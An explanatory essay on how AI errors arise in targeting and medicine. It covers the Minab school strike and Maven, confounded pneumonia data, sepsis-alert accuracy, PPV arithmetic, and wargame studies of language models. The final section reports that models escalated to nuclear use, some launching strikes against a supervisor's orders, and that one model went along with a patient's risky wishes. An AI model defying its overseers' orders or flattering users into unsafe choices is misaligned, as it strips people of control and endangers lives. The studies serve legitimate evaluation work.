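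People did review the target. The military's "kill chain", the sequence from intelligence to launch, traditionally includes intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the site's classification nevertheless stayed high throughout. Suppose five reviewers each have an even chance of noticing a wrong classification. If they check independently, all five will miss only one error in 32. If they all consult the same database entry, the others will probably miss any error that one of them misses, so the four extra reviews add almost nothing.

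The officials also said that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI and assumed that it would flag stale or inconsistent intelligence that they were not catching themselves. It is unclear where this assumption came from. Palantir had people at Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, but the company says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for data quality, but added that users of such tools often form working assumptions that differ from the contract.

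The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams might have asked what the building was. These teams map where civilians live and work and suggest less risky ways to attack. The Pentagon had expanded them after a 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians whom the military had misidentified. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the department cut several of the teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in total, and Centcom's own team went from ten people to one. No team member reviewed Minab, which the officials blamed on both the cuts and a separate decision to keep the teams out of planning. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but never compulsory, and the Los Angeles Times article says it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

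After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because it doesn't include how many targets were checked or how many errors were missed. The new functions also may not have saved the school, because software can detect a conflict between two sources only if it receives both, and in 2026 the analyst's note was still in a separate system.

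### Whether AI chose the school

Accounts of Maven's part in the strike differ. The New Indian Express cites a Washington Post report that the military used Maven to generate and prioritise targets in Iran. It also cites Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, who said that humans kept the final say over what to attack. It concludes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. These accounts are compatible if staff supplied the site, software ranked it and people approved it. In that case, Maven would have acted as decision support, with humans in the loop.

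Minab can reasonably be called a human error. People misclassified the site, or failed to reclassify it, years before the war. People also set the pace, cut the civilian-harm teams and approved the strike, and staff working on paper from the same data could have made the same mistake. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Nothing in the published accounts contradicts this, if "at fault" means that the software did not work as designed.

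But this case mostly concerns where the error began. If CSIS's tenfold figure is right, planners without Maven could have prepared roughly 100 targets for the first day rather than 1,000. Minab might still have been on the shorter list, because the Guard's navy was a priority, but staff would have had more time for each target. The officials named over-reliance on AI as one cause, alongside old intelligence, rushed planning and staff cuts. It seems that people introduced the error, and that the software helped them act on it faster and gave some of them the false impression that it had been checked.

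The role of language models is even less certain. CSIS notes press reports that the Pentagon used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven during the war. A language model may therefore have handled the list that included Minab, but its use somewhere in the campaign is only weak evidence that it was used for a particular target. Settling the question would require the system's logs, which are not public.

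### The UN finding and the unpublished report

In September the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, ruling out a stray missile or spillover from an attack on the compound next door. This fits the account of the old classification, since the missiles would have hit the building planners had selected.

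According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission also said that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and failed to verify it adequately. Bloomberg's officials did not stress this. If the mission is right, planners may have had two weak pieces of evidence that seemed to support each other, though neither established what the building was. Believing the site was military would have made the commander's presence more plausible, and believing the commander was there would have made the site seem more military.

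The mission found that the United States was reckless, not just negligent, because it was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. This is in tension with the officials' account that reviewers were confident in the classification, since a person who is sure of a target does not knowingly take that risk. But a command can know that its intelligence is old and that its schedule leaves no time to check it, even if nobody suspects a particular building. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and looking at a recent image was surely feasible. How much blame falls on individuals depends on who knew how old the data was, which the Pentagon's report might show.

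The mission's report is not legally binding. The White House dismissed it, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, citing what it called the Human Rights Council's anti-American and antisemitic record. These objections concern the body behind the report and do not address the evidence about the school. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quotes a journalist who said that the school served children of the Guard's navy personnel and that Iran was using civilians as shields. The UN experts found no evidence that the school was used for military purposes, and teaching the children of navy personnel does not make a school a military target.

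There is no final count of the dead. Iranian state media reported 168. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's count of 156, including 120 schoolchildren, and an independent count of 157, including 123 children. The counts differ mainly in the number of adults.

The Pentagon opened its formal investigation in March, under a general from outside Centcom. Officials say the report has been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to delay it until after the elections, though a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completing it. On 22 November,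 after the elections, the government had still not explained the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026). The same day, the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), relayed an Iranian report that Tehran had begun proceedings in the United States and four European countries.

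### Patients who looked safe because doctors had treated them

A record was out of date at Minab. In the best-known medical example of misleading data, the records were accurate and the model's prediction was correct, but acting on the prediction could have killed people.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) recounts a 1990s research project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. The most accurate model was a neural network, whose inner workings are hard for people to read. The researchers also trained another model on the same data that produced readable rules. One rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

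Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The model had learned the combined effect of asthma and intensive care and attributed it to asthma alone.

Suppose that 30% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die at home and 5% would die in intensive care, while 10% of other patients die under ordinary care. The hospital's records contain the 5% and 10% death rates but almost no data on asthma patients treated at home, so a model trained on them would predict that asthma patients are at lower risk. A hospital that used the model to choose whom to send home would start with the asthma patients. Their death rate would rise from 5% to 30% because they would lose the intensive care that had kept it low.

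More of the usual testing would not have revealed this. Engineers normally train a model on some patients' records and test how well it predicts the outcomes of the rest. But the asthma patients in the test group had also received intensive care, so the model would have correctly predicted their survival, which would have raised its score.

The project's researchers decided against using the neural network on patients. They could have corrected for asthma, but they had found that problem only through the readable model, and the network might have contained others like it. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that is nearly as easy to read as a list of rules and about as accurate as the best alternatives. It adds up a separate contribution from each factor, plus some from pairs of factors:

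log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + contributions from pairs

The log-odds are a rescaled form of the probability, and each f is a curve or step that a doctor can look at. When trained on the pneumonia data, the model again treated asthma as protective, but doctors could see this and delete or change that one term. This only helps with patterns that a doctor recognises as wrong. It also doesn't supply the missing figure for how patients with asthma would do without intensive care, because nearly all of those in the records had it.

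The hospital software that ranked patients by predicted cost had the same fault, because past bills reflected unequal access to care. Similarly, if an army trains software on the targets its officers chose in the past, the software learns the officers' habits, including any mistakes nobody corrected.

### When the cases change

A model trained on good data about one population can still fail on another. Sometimes the mix of cases changes, as when a clinic starts to see much older patients. Sometimes the same signs come to mean something different, as when a new disease causes fevers like those of a familiar one. A model fitted to the earlier cases still applies the old relationship between signs and disease.

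Many American hospitals used software from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) attributes the decision to false alerts after the pandemic had changed who was in the hospital. Wong and colleagues (2021) found that daily sepsis alerts across 24 hospitals rose by 43% after COVID-19 arrived, while the number of patients fell by 35%.

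Some of the extra alerts may have been right, because COVID-19 patients were often gravely ill and the virus can cause sepsis. But nurses had to respond to many more alerts when they had the least time to do so, and they could not tell from an individual alert that the patients no longer resembled those in the training data.

Even without a change as extreme as a pandemic, a model can do worse when it moves to another hospital in the same city. Subasri and colleagues (2025), in JAMA Network Open, used records from seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicts death within two weeks. The model did harmfully worse when they trained it on patients from community hospitals and applied it to those at academic hospitals. They did not find the same harm in the other direction. A hospital that buys a model after reading about its success elsewhere may therefore know little about how well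 the model will work for its own patients.

In war, an enemy can deliberately create conditions that differ from the software's training data. If the software learned to recognise tanks in open fields, an enemy can hide its tanks under nets or in barns, and the software may report with high confidence that the landscape is empty.

### Checks that would have exposed these faults

Checking the Minab site would have taken little time. Someone with the authority to take it off the target list needed to look at a recent picture of it before reading its classification. If each check takes ten minutes, 1,000 targets need about 167 hours of work, which a team of ten, the size of Centcom's civilian-harm team before the cuts, could finish in two long days. Some sites would take much longer, and a satellite image can't always show what happens inside a building, but a commercial satellite had photographed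 this school's playground in 2018.

A database could also show when someone last confirmed each site's classification, and the software could keep a site off target lists if that date is too old. Analysts' notes about a site would need to go into the same record. These checks would probably flag many harmless discrepancies, and hurried planners would be tempted to dismiss them without checking, so a commander would have to accept a shorter list when staff can't clear the warnings in time.

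A useful way to check a model trained on patient records is to ask how doctors responded to each input. Patients with asthma were given intensive care, so a hospital can't rely on their outcomes to decide whom to send home. Clinicians can check whether any of the model's largest effects contradict what they know, and engineers can look for patients who didn't get the usual treatment. If there are too few, further analysis of the same records won't show what happens without that treatment. The hospital should then either not use the model for that decision or run a careful trial in patients for whom both options are reasonable.

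To detect distribution shift, a hospital can compare its current patients with those in the training data by age, diagnosis and laboratory results. It can also run the model for a few weeks without showing staff its predictions, then compare them with what happened to the patients. Michigan's staff could notice their problem more easily because it produced extra alerts. When a shift makes software miss cases, there are fewer alerts, so someone also has to review the charts of a random sample of patients who never set off an alert to see whether any had sepsis.

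## Testing accuracy before use, and what an error rate means

Once the goal is set and the data checked, testers must measure how often the system is right by running it on cases whose true answers they know. For software that flags things, such as patients with a disease or vehicles that are tanks, each case has one of four outcomes. The software can flag a true case (a true positive), miss a true case (a *false negative*), flag a non-case (a *false positive*), or correctly leave a non-case unflagged (a true negative).

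These counts give three percentages. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the software flags, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. A nurse who sees an alert, or an officer who receives a proposed target, mostly needs the PPV, because all they know so far is that the software flagged that patient or target.

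The PPV depends on how common true cases are:

PPV = s·p / (s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p))

Here s is the sensitivity, c is the specificity, and p is the share of true cases among everyone screened. The top of the fraction represents the true cases that the software flags, and the bottom adds the non-cases it flags by mistake.

### One system, several error rates

Suppose a system with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity screens 100,000 people in each of two places. In the first, 1% of the people are true cases, and in the second, 20% are.

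| | 1% are true cases | 20% are true cases |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| True cases flagged | 900 | 18,000 |
| True cases missed | 100 | 2,000 |
| Non-cases flagged | 990 | 800 |
| PPV | 48% | 96% |

The software is identical in both places. In the first, more than half of its flags are wrong because there are so many non-cases that the 1% it wrongly flags outnumber the true cases it finds.

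This is why a reported "10% error rate" means little by itself. In the 1% column, the seller could truthfully report an error rate of 10% (the share of true cases missed), 1% (the share of non-cases flagged), 1.1% (the share of all people misclassified) or 52% (the share of flags that are wrong). Software that never flagged anyone would be useless, yet it would misclassify only 1% of people, slightly fewer than the seller's software. The 10% error that Israeli officers reported for Lavender apparently came from checking names it had marked, so it corresponds to a PPV of 90% and doesn't show how many militants the software missed.

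War can produce far more lopsided numbers than those in the table. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites Pentagon advisers who reported nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have had to counter, and 41,000 aircraft sorties, in the first 30 days of combat in Iraq in 2003. If every sortie had passed in front of a Patriot and the computer had mistaken just one aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, it would still have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

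The error rate also depends on what counts as one case. Stadelmann gives the example of inspection software that judges 95% of images correctly. If an item takes 30 images to inspect and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error on an item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%.

### Where to set the threshold

Most of these systems calculate a score for each case and flag those above a threshold that someone chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. Only a better model or better data can reduce missed cases and false alarms together.

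*Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues, 2024) compared two eye-screening programs on photographs of the same 758 patients with diabetes in Poland. Human graders judged that 142 of the patients needed a referral. IDx-DR missed one of them and RetCAD missed 15. But IDx-DR also flagged 191 of the 616 patients who did not need a referral, while RetCAD flagged 32. IDx-DR therefore found 14 more patients who needed a referral but flagged 159 more who did not, or about 11 for each extra patient found. Some of the difference may come from the algorithms themselves, but changing the referral threshold within one program involves the same kind of trade-off.

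Whether 11 needless referrals are acceptable depends on the harm they do. In a city with plenty of eye specialists, some people lose an afternoon, but in a region with only one, the referrals may delay treatment for someone who is going blind.

If a missed case does harm M, a false alarm does harm F and the case has probability p of being true, flagging it does less expected harm than not flagging it when p·M is greater than (1 − p)·F, or equivalently when p is above F / (F + M). A clinic that thinks a miss is 11 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore flag anyone whose probability of having the condition is above one in 12, about 8%.

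Engineers can estimate p, but M and F are value judgments. For a weapon, F includes killing a civilian and M includes leaving an attacker free to kill someone else. An officer whose soldiers are under fire and a family living next to the target would probably assign very different numbers to M and F. Anyone who accepts the manufacturer's default threshold also accepts some weighting of M against F, perhaps without noticing.

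### A sepsis alarm that missed two-thirds of cases

Hundreds of American hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published an independent test of it, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They reviewed 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. The model had scored each patient every 15 minutes, and the team counted a score of 6 or more as an alert.

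Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The model missed 1,709 of these, so its sensitivity was 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and patients developed sepsis in 843 of those, a positive predictive value of 12%. Staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

Doctors had already spotted many of the sepsis patients the model flagged. An alert could most plausibly have helped those who had not received timely antibiotics, and the model flagged only 183 of them, about one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

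Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. AUC, the usual summary measure, is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap to definitions. Epic's developers identified sepsis partly from hospital bills and dated its start to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh of the Michigan team said Epic's analysis was not wrong but answered a less useful question. Fierce Healthcare reported that Epic pointed out its customers could look up accuracy measurements on its website.

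Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model to its own patients. It performed better than the old version at all four. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, its PPV was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. At Michigan, sensitivity was 0.60, specificity was 0.83 and the share of true cases was 0.041, so the formula gives a PPV of 13%, matching the low end of that range.

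The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have missed more patients if it had used Emory's threshold.

Even the 60% is a high estimate. The developer advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out people who developed sepsis in that window. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of the total. The study also identified sepsis partly by whether clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a case nobody treated could not count as a miss.

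A preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, shows how much the error rate depends on whether each hospital stay or each prediction is counted. They ran the second version, without local tuning, at three hospitals near Boston and hid its scores from staff. When they counted each stay once, the AUC was 0.86, which sounds excellent, and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, there were 24 false alerts for every true one, which is closer to what nurses experience.

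The results by age show that the reliability of an alert depends on more than how common the disease is. The PPV was 14% for patients over 69 and 23% for those under 34, even though sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, which would otherwise have made alerts about them more reliable. The model's specificity fell from 99% in the young to 68% in the old because many old people in hospital look ill in the ways the model picks up.

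### An eye test with the rules fixed in advance

Hospitals used the sepsis model for years before outsiders published a test of it, whereas IDx-DR, the retinopathy screening device, was tested before it was used. Abràmoff and colleagues discussed their targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity with the FDA beforehand. An outside company locked the software before the trial and kept the manufacturer away from the system and its results until it ended. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes with another camera, and graders who could not see the device's results decided who had the disease.

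The device missed 25 of the 198 people with the disease, a sensitivity of 87%. It correctly cleared 556 of the 621 people without it, a specificity of about 90%. In an earlier, easier laboratory test, a nearly identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97%. The researchers attributed the drop to a stricter standard for judging who had the disease, photographs taken by newly trained clinic staff, and a less selected group of patients.

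The lock mattered because the manufacturer paid for the trial. Partway through, the team began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases, so the patients were not a random sample, and 24% of them had the disease. About 73% of the patients the device flagged had the disease. With the same sensitivity and specificity, that share would fall to about 51% in a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease.

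Better testing explains only part of the gap between the two systems, because their tasks also differ. Retinopathy is already visible in the photograph, whereas a sepsis model has to predict a condition that may not have begun.

Later results for IDx-DR have depended heavily on the quality of the photographs. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested it on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital, and 37% of them got no result. In the American trial, poor images prevented a result for only 4% of people. But staff there could retake rejected pictures and widen the pupils with eye drops, which nearly a quarter of participants needed. The German protocol allowed neither. In the German study, patients without a result were over 60 on average, while those with one averaged 46. When the device gave a result, it overrated the severity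 of the disease in 41% of patients and underrated it in 5%.

Another study supports the accuracy of its negative results. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* covers 1,350 patients screened between 2021 and 2023. The device could not grade 209 of them, but two specialists agreed with all 795 of its "no disease" results.

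The measured sensitivity also changes with the definition of disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% when specialists used one grading scheme and 68% when they used another. A buyer comparing two devices may therefore see a difference in published sensitivity that comes from the grading schemes.

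A prospective study from Liberia, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, tested another system that reads retinal photographs by itself, this time in an ordinary outpatient setting. Compared with human graders, it had a sensitivity of 90.9% and a specificity of 99.7%, yet its PPV was 71.4%. Those figures imply that only about 1% of the participants had disease that needed referral. This is close to the first column of the invented example, where the PPV was 48%, and the extra 0.7 points of specificity account for nearly all of the increase to 71%.

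A system can also perform well overall but poorly on one condition. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that, in a test at an Indian public clinic, the AI had a sensitivity of 79% for disease that needs a referral but only 26.5% for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that threatens sight.

### Maven's recognition figures

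The few public figures on how well the Pentagon's Maven software recognises objects are old. In December 2017, a week after trials began in the Middle East, an early version identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In bad conditions its accuracy fell below 30%. The 80% and 60% figures come from different tasks, so the drop does not mean that the software got worse.

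The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer figure. Image recognition has improved since 2024 and Maven's probably has too, but outsiders can't tell by how much. Its use has also grown, to more than 100,000 personnel according to Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. A US admiral has said that the platform can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. At that rate, if even 5% of recommendations were wrong, there would be 50 wrong recommendations every hour.

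The 60% figure also doesn't show how likely a marked vehicle is to be a tank, which is what an officer would most want to know. Suppose the figure is a sensitivity, and the software scans an area with 100 tanks and 10,000 other vehicles. It marks 60 of the tanks. If its specificity is 99%, it also marks 100 other vehicles, so most of the marks are wrong. If its specificity is 99.9%, it marks only ten other vehicles, and six in seven marks are right. The public figures aren't enough to determine which specificity is closer to the true one.

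Comparing 60% with 84% also leaves out the time analysts need. Software that finds 60% of the tanks across a whole region may find more than analysts who find 84% of those in the small part they have time to examine. An analyst who reviews the software's marks can throw out false ones, but is unlikely to notice the tanks it never marked.

### What military tests can't easily reproduce

Enemies adapt to the software, so a sensitivity measured in testing may no longer hold a few months later. They can use camouflage to hide real targets, which lowers sensitivity, or decoys to add false ones, which lowers the PPV, depending on which error suits them. Brookings recommends having a friendly team play the enemy during testing, but that team can only try the tricks it thinks of.

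Rare errors are hard to measure because it takes so many trials. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/n. To show with that confidence that a system mistakes fewer than one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, they would need around 30,000 passes by friendly aircraft without a mistake. Simulations can provide that many trials, but the result then depends on how well they reproduce real radar, weather and crews.

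A test can also use the wrong mix of cases. According to Brookings, American Patriot units went to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks, but spent the war with many allied aircraft overhead. A test with many missiles and few friendly jets would have made the system's warnings look far more trustworthy than they were.

After a strike, an army may never learn whether the people it hit were civilians. Suppose it hits 100 people whom its software flagged, and 20 of them were civilians. If it discovers only half of those mistakes, its records will show a PPV of 90% when the real figure was 80%. The records also contain little about people the software did not flag, so nobody can calculate the software's sensitivity. The sepsis studies had a mild form of this problem because untreated cases dropped out of the count, but a hospital can review the charts afterward.

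All this makes independent testers more valuable, but the Pentagon has fewer of them. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American research institute, reported in March 2026 that Defense Secretary Hegseth had halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office, according to a Tom's Hardware article that SoylentNews reposted.

### What a test report must contain

Before a hospital or a military unit relies on a system, it should have a written report that includes:

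- The exact version of the software and the threshold the testers used. If either changes, the figures no longer apply.
- Where the cases came from, how the testers chose them and what share were true cases, so that users can work out the PPV for their own setting.
- What counted as the truth, who decided it, and whether those people could see the software's answers.
- All four counts, in the unit that users will face, such as alerts per shift or proposed targets per day. An AUC is not enough: *Transforming sepsis management* also asks for sensitivity and PPV at thresholds that clinics would really use.
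- The cases without a usable result, and what happens to the figures if they all count as failures. Abràmoff and colleagues did this for 40 people who had no completed human grading, and the device's sensitivity fell from 87% to 81%.
- The margin of error, and separate results for the groups and conditions where failure is most likely or most costly, such as elderly patients or vehicles in snow.
- How well people do the same job. In earlier studies, eye specialists who examined patients directly found between 33% and 73% of cases by the same standard, which makes the device's 87% look a good deal better.
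- Who paid for the test and who could see or change anything before it ended.
- Whether using the system improved what happened to people. This is often missing even in medicine. According to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, most of the evidence on AI eye screening comes from accuracy studies and not from trials that followed patients' health.

The eye trial provides most of the items on this list, but not the last. For Maven, the public information includes a comparison with human analysts and one figure for performance in bad conditions. The Pentagon may have a much fuller report, and if so, commanders should read it before approving targets from the platform.

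## Language models asked to make military and medical decisions

Sensitivity and specificity describe software that sorts cases into fixed categories. Users can put any question to a *large language model* (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, including how to respond to an invasion or whether a headache needs urgent care. Developers did not build these models for either question, but people now use them close to both kinds of decision. According to press reports, Maven included Claude during the Iran war. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 66% of American physicians used language models.

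### Why they fail differently from a classifier

A language model writes its reply one word or word fragment at a time, picking each at random, with likelier ones picked more often. Developers first train it to predict text from a huge collection of documents. They then adjust it to produce more of the replies that human raters prefer, a step called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

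Neither step sets a goal for triage or for managing a crisis. The makers of an eye-screening device choose a threshold that trades missed cases against false alarms. In a language model, that trade-off is a by-product of training that nobody chooses, and testers can discover it only by trying many cases.

The answers also depend on how the question is worded. Wu and colleagues had physicians choose changes to a medical case, such as an extra item in the patient's history, that should not alter the right advice. Every model they tested scored worse on the changed cases. An irrelevant change anywhere in the question can affect a language model's answer, whereas a classifier that takes in ten numbers has only ten inputs that could change.

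A language model's wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer looks identical to a complete one, and they cite work in which models confidently described images they had not been given.

Models also tend to go along with the person asking, perhaps because human raters like to be agreed with. A case in *First, do NOHARM* may be an example. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and sending her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, cited her wishes and the lack of alternatives, and recommended continuing with a slower infusion and protective drugs. Its plan includes doses, timings and monitoring, and a hurried reader could easily take it for good practice.

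### Models as national leaders

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight copies of one model each ran an invented country. On each of 14 simulated days, every copy could send messages and choose up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Another language model then summarised the consequences. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without RLHF. The simulations started from a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack.

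All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even when the scenario started calmly. They tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). That paper also describes a 2025 study with similar results for 12 later models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

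A model's tendency to escalate matters more if people in the same position would hold back. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models with human experts in a two-move crisis between the United States and China. The models and the humans agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or only to give the team's moves. The models failed to reflect the players' different backgrounds and preferences.

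Those models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Both sides moved at the same time, and the side with the more escalatory action gained territory. A large enough lead won the game. Once a player reached the nuclear part of the list, an accident had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing its choice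 with a more extreme one.

Twenty of the 21 games reached the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use.

| Model | Games at or above tactical nuclear use | Games at or above a strategic nuclear threat | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one game, by choice) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two games, both through the accident rule) |

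The models never chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest move they chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. Without a deadline, it reached the tactical level in one game out of six and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. Payne suspects that RLHF gave the model a preference for restraint that the prospect of certain defeat can override, but he notes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it.

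The share of games with a deliberate nuclear strike may be lower than the headline figure of 95%. Payne counts every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, including two that only threaten attacks on cities. The count also includes moves that the accident rule made more severe.

### Later tests of single decisions

No direct rerun of Payne's game appears to have been published yet, but two studies from August 2026 asked some of the same models and newer ones to make nuclear decisions.

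*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers are from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that has worked on military language-model systems for the US government. They varied which country the model advised, and each model answered every version five times, which gave about 380,000 responses. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Llama 4 Maverick and the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.

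In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers. Most of these recommendations were for threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

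All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Some of the disagreement is mild, such as four votes for threatening conventional force and one for using it. Some may also arise because the researchers shuffled the options each time, and models can favour certain positions in a list. But an officer who asks once sees only one answer, with no sign that another run might differ.

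These rates look far lower than Payne's, partly because they are per answer and his are per game. His games had about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. With a 10% chance, about 96% would. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's rules and from having an opponent who also escalates.

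*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested how much the language of the question matters. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike always guaranteed victory, and the prompt deliberately left out civilians and ethics. In one version, the country was already certain to win without a strike.

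Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched the needless strike in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 runs in Japanese. With the English prompt and an added instruction to write out all its analysis in English, it launched in 93% of runs. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it launched in 37%. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. One of them was GPT-5.2, which launched in all 30 English runs, although it had held back in Payne's games when there was no deadline.

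Touchent suggests that Japanese text reflects the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki more strongly, so models reasoning in Japanese consider the human suffering. Replies in Japanese did contain more moral vocabulary, but he could not inspect the training data, and no model mentioned either city.

### What the escalation results support

These studies are not forecasts of what a model would do in a real crisis, because the researchers made the models choose from a menu, which removes some of the safest answers. Touchent found that several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so he presented the decision as a move in a board game. His launch rates leave out those refusals. A real adviser could also ask for more information or propose an unlisted option.

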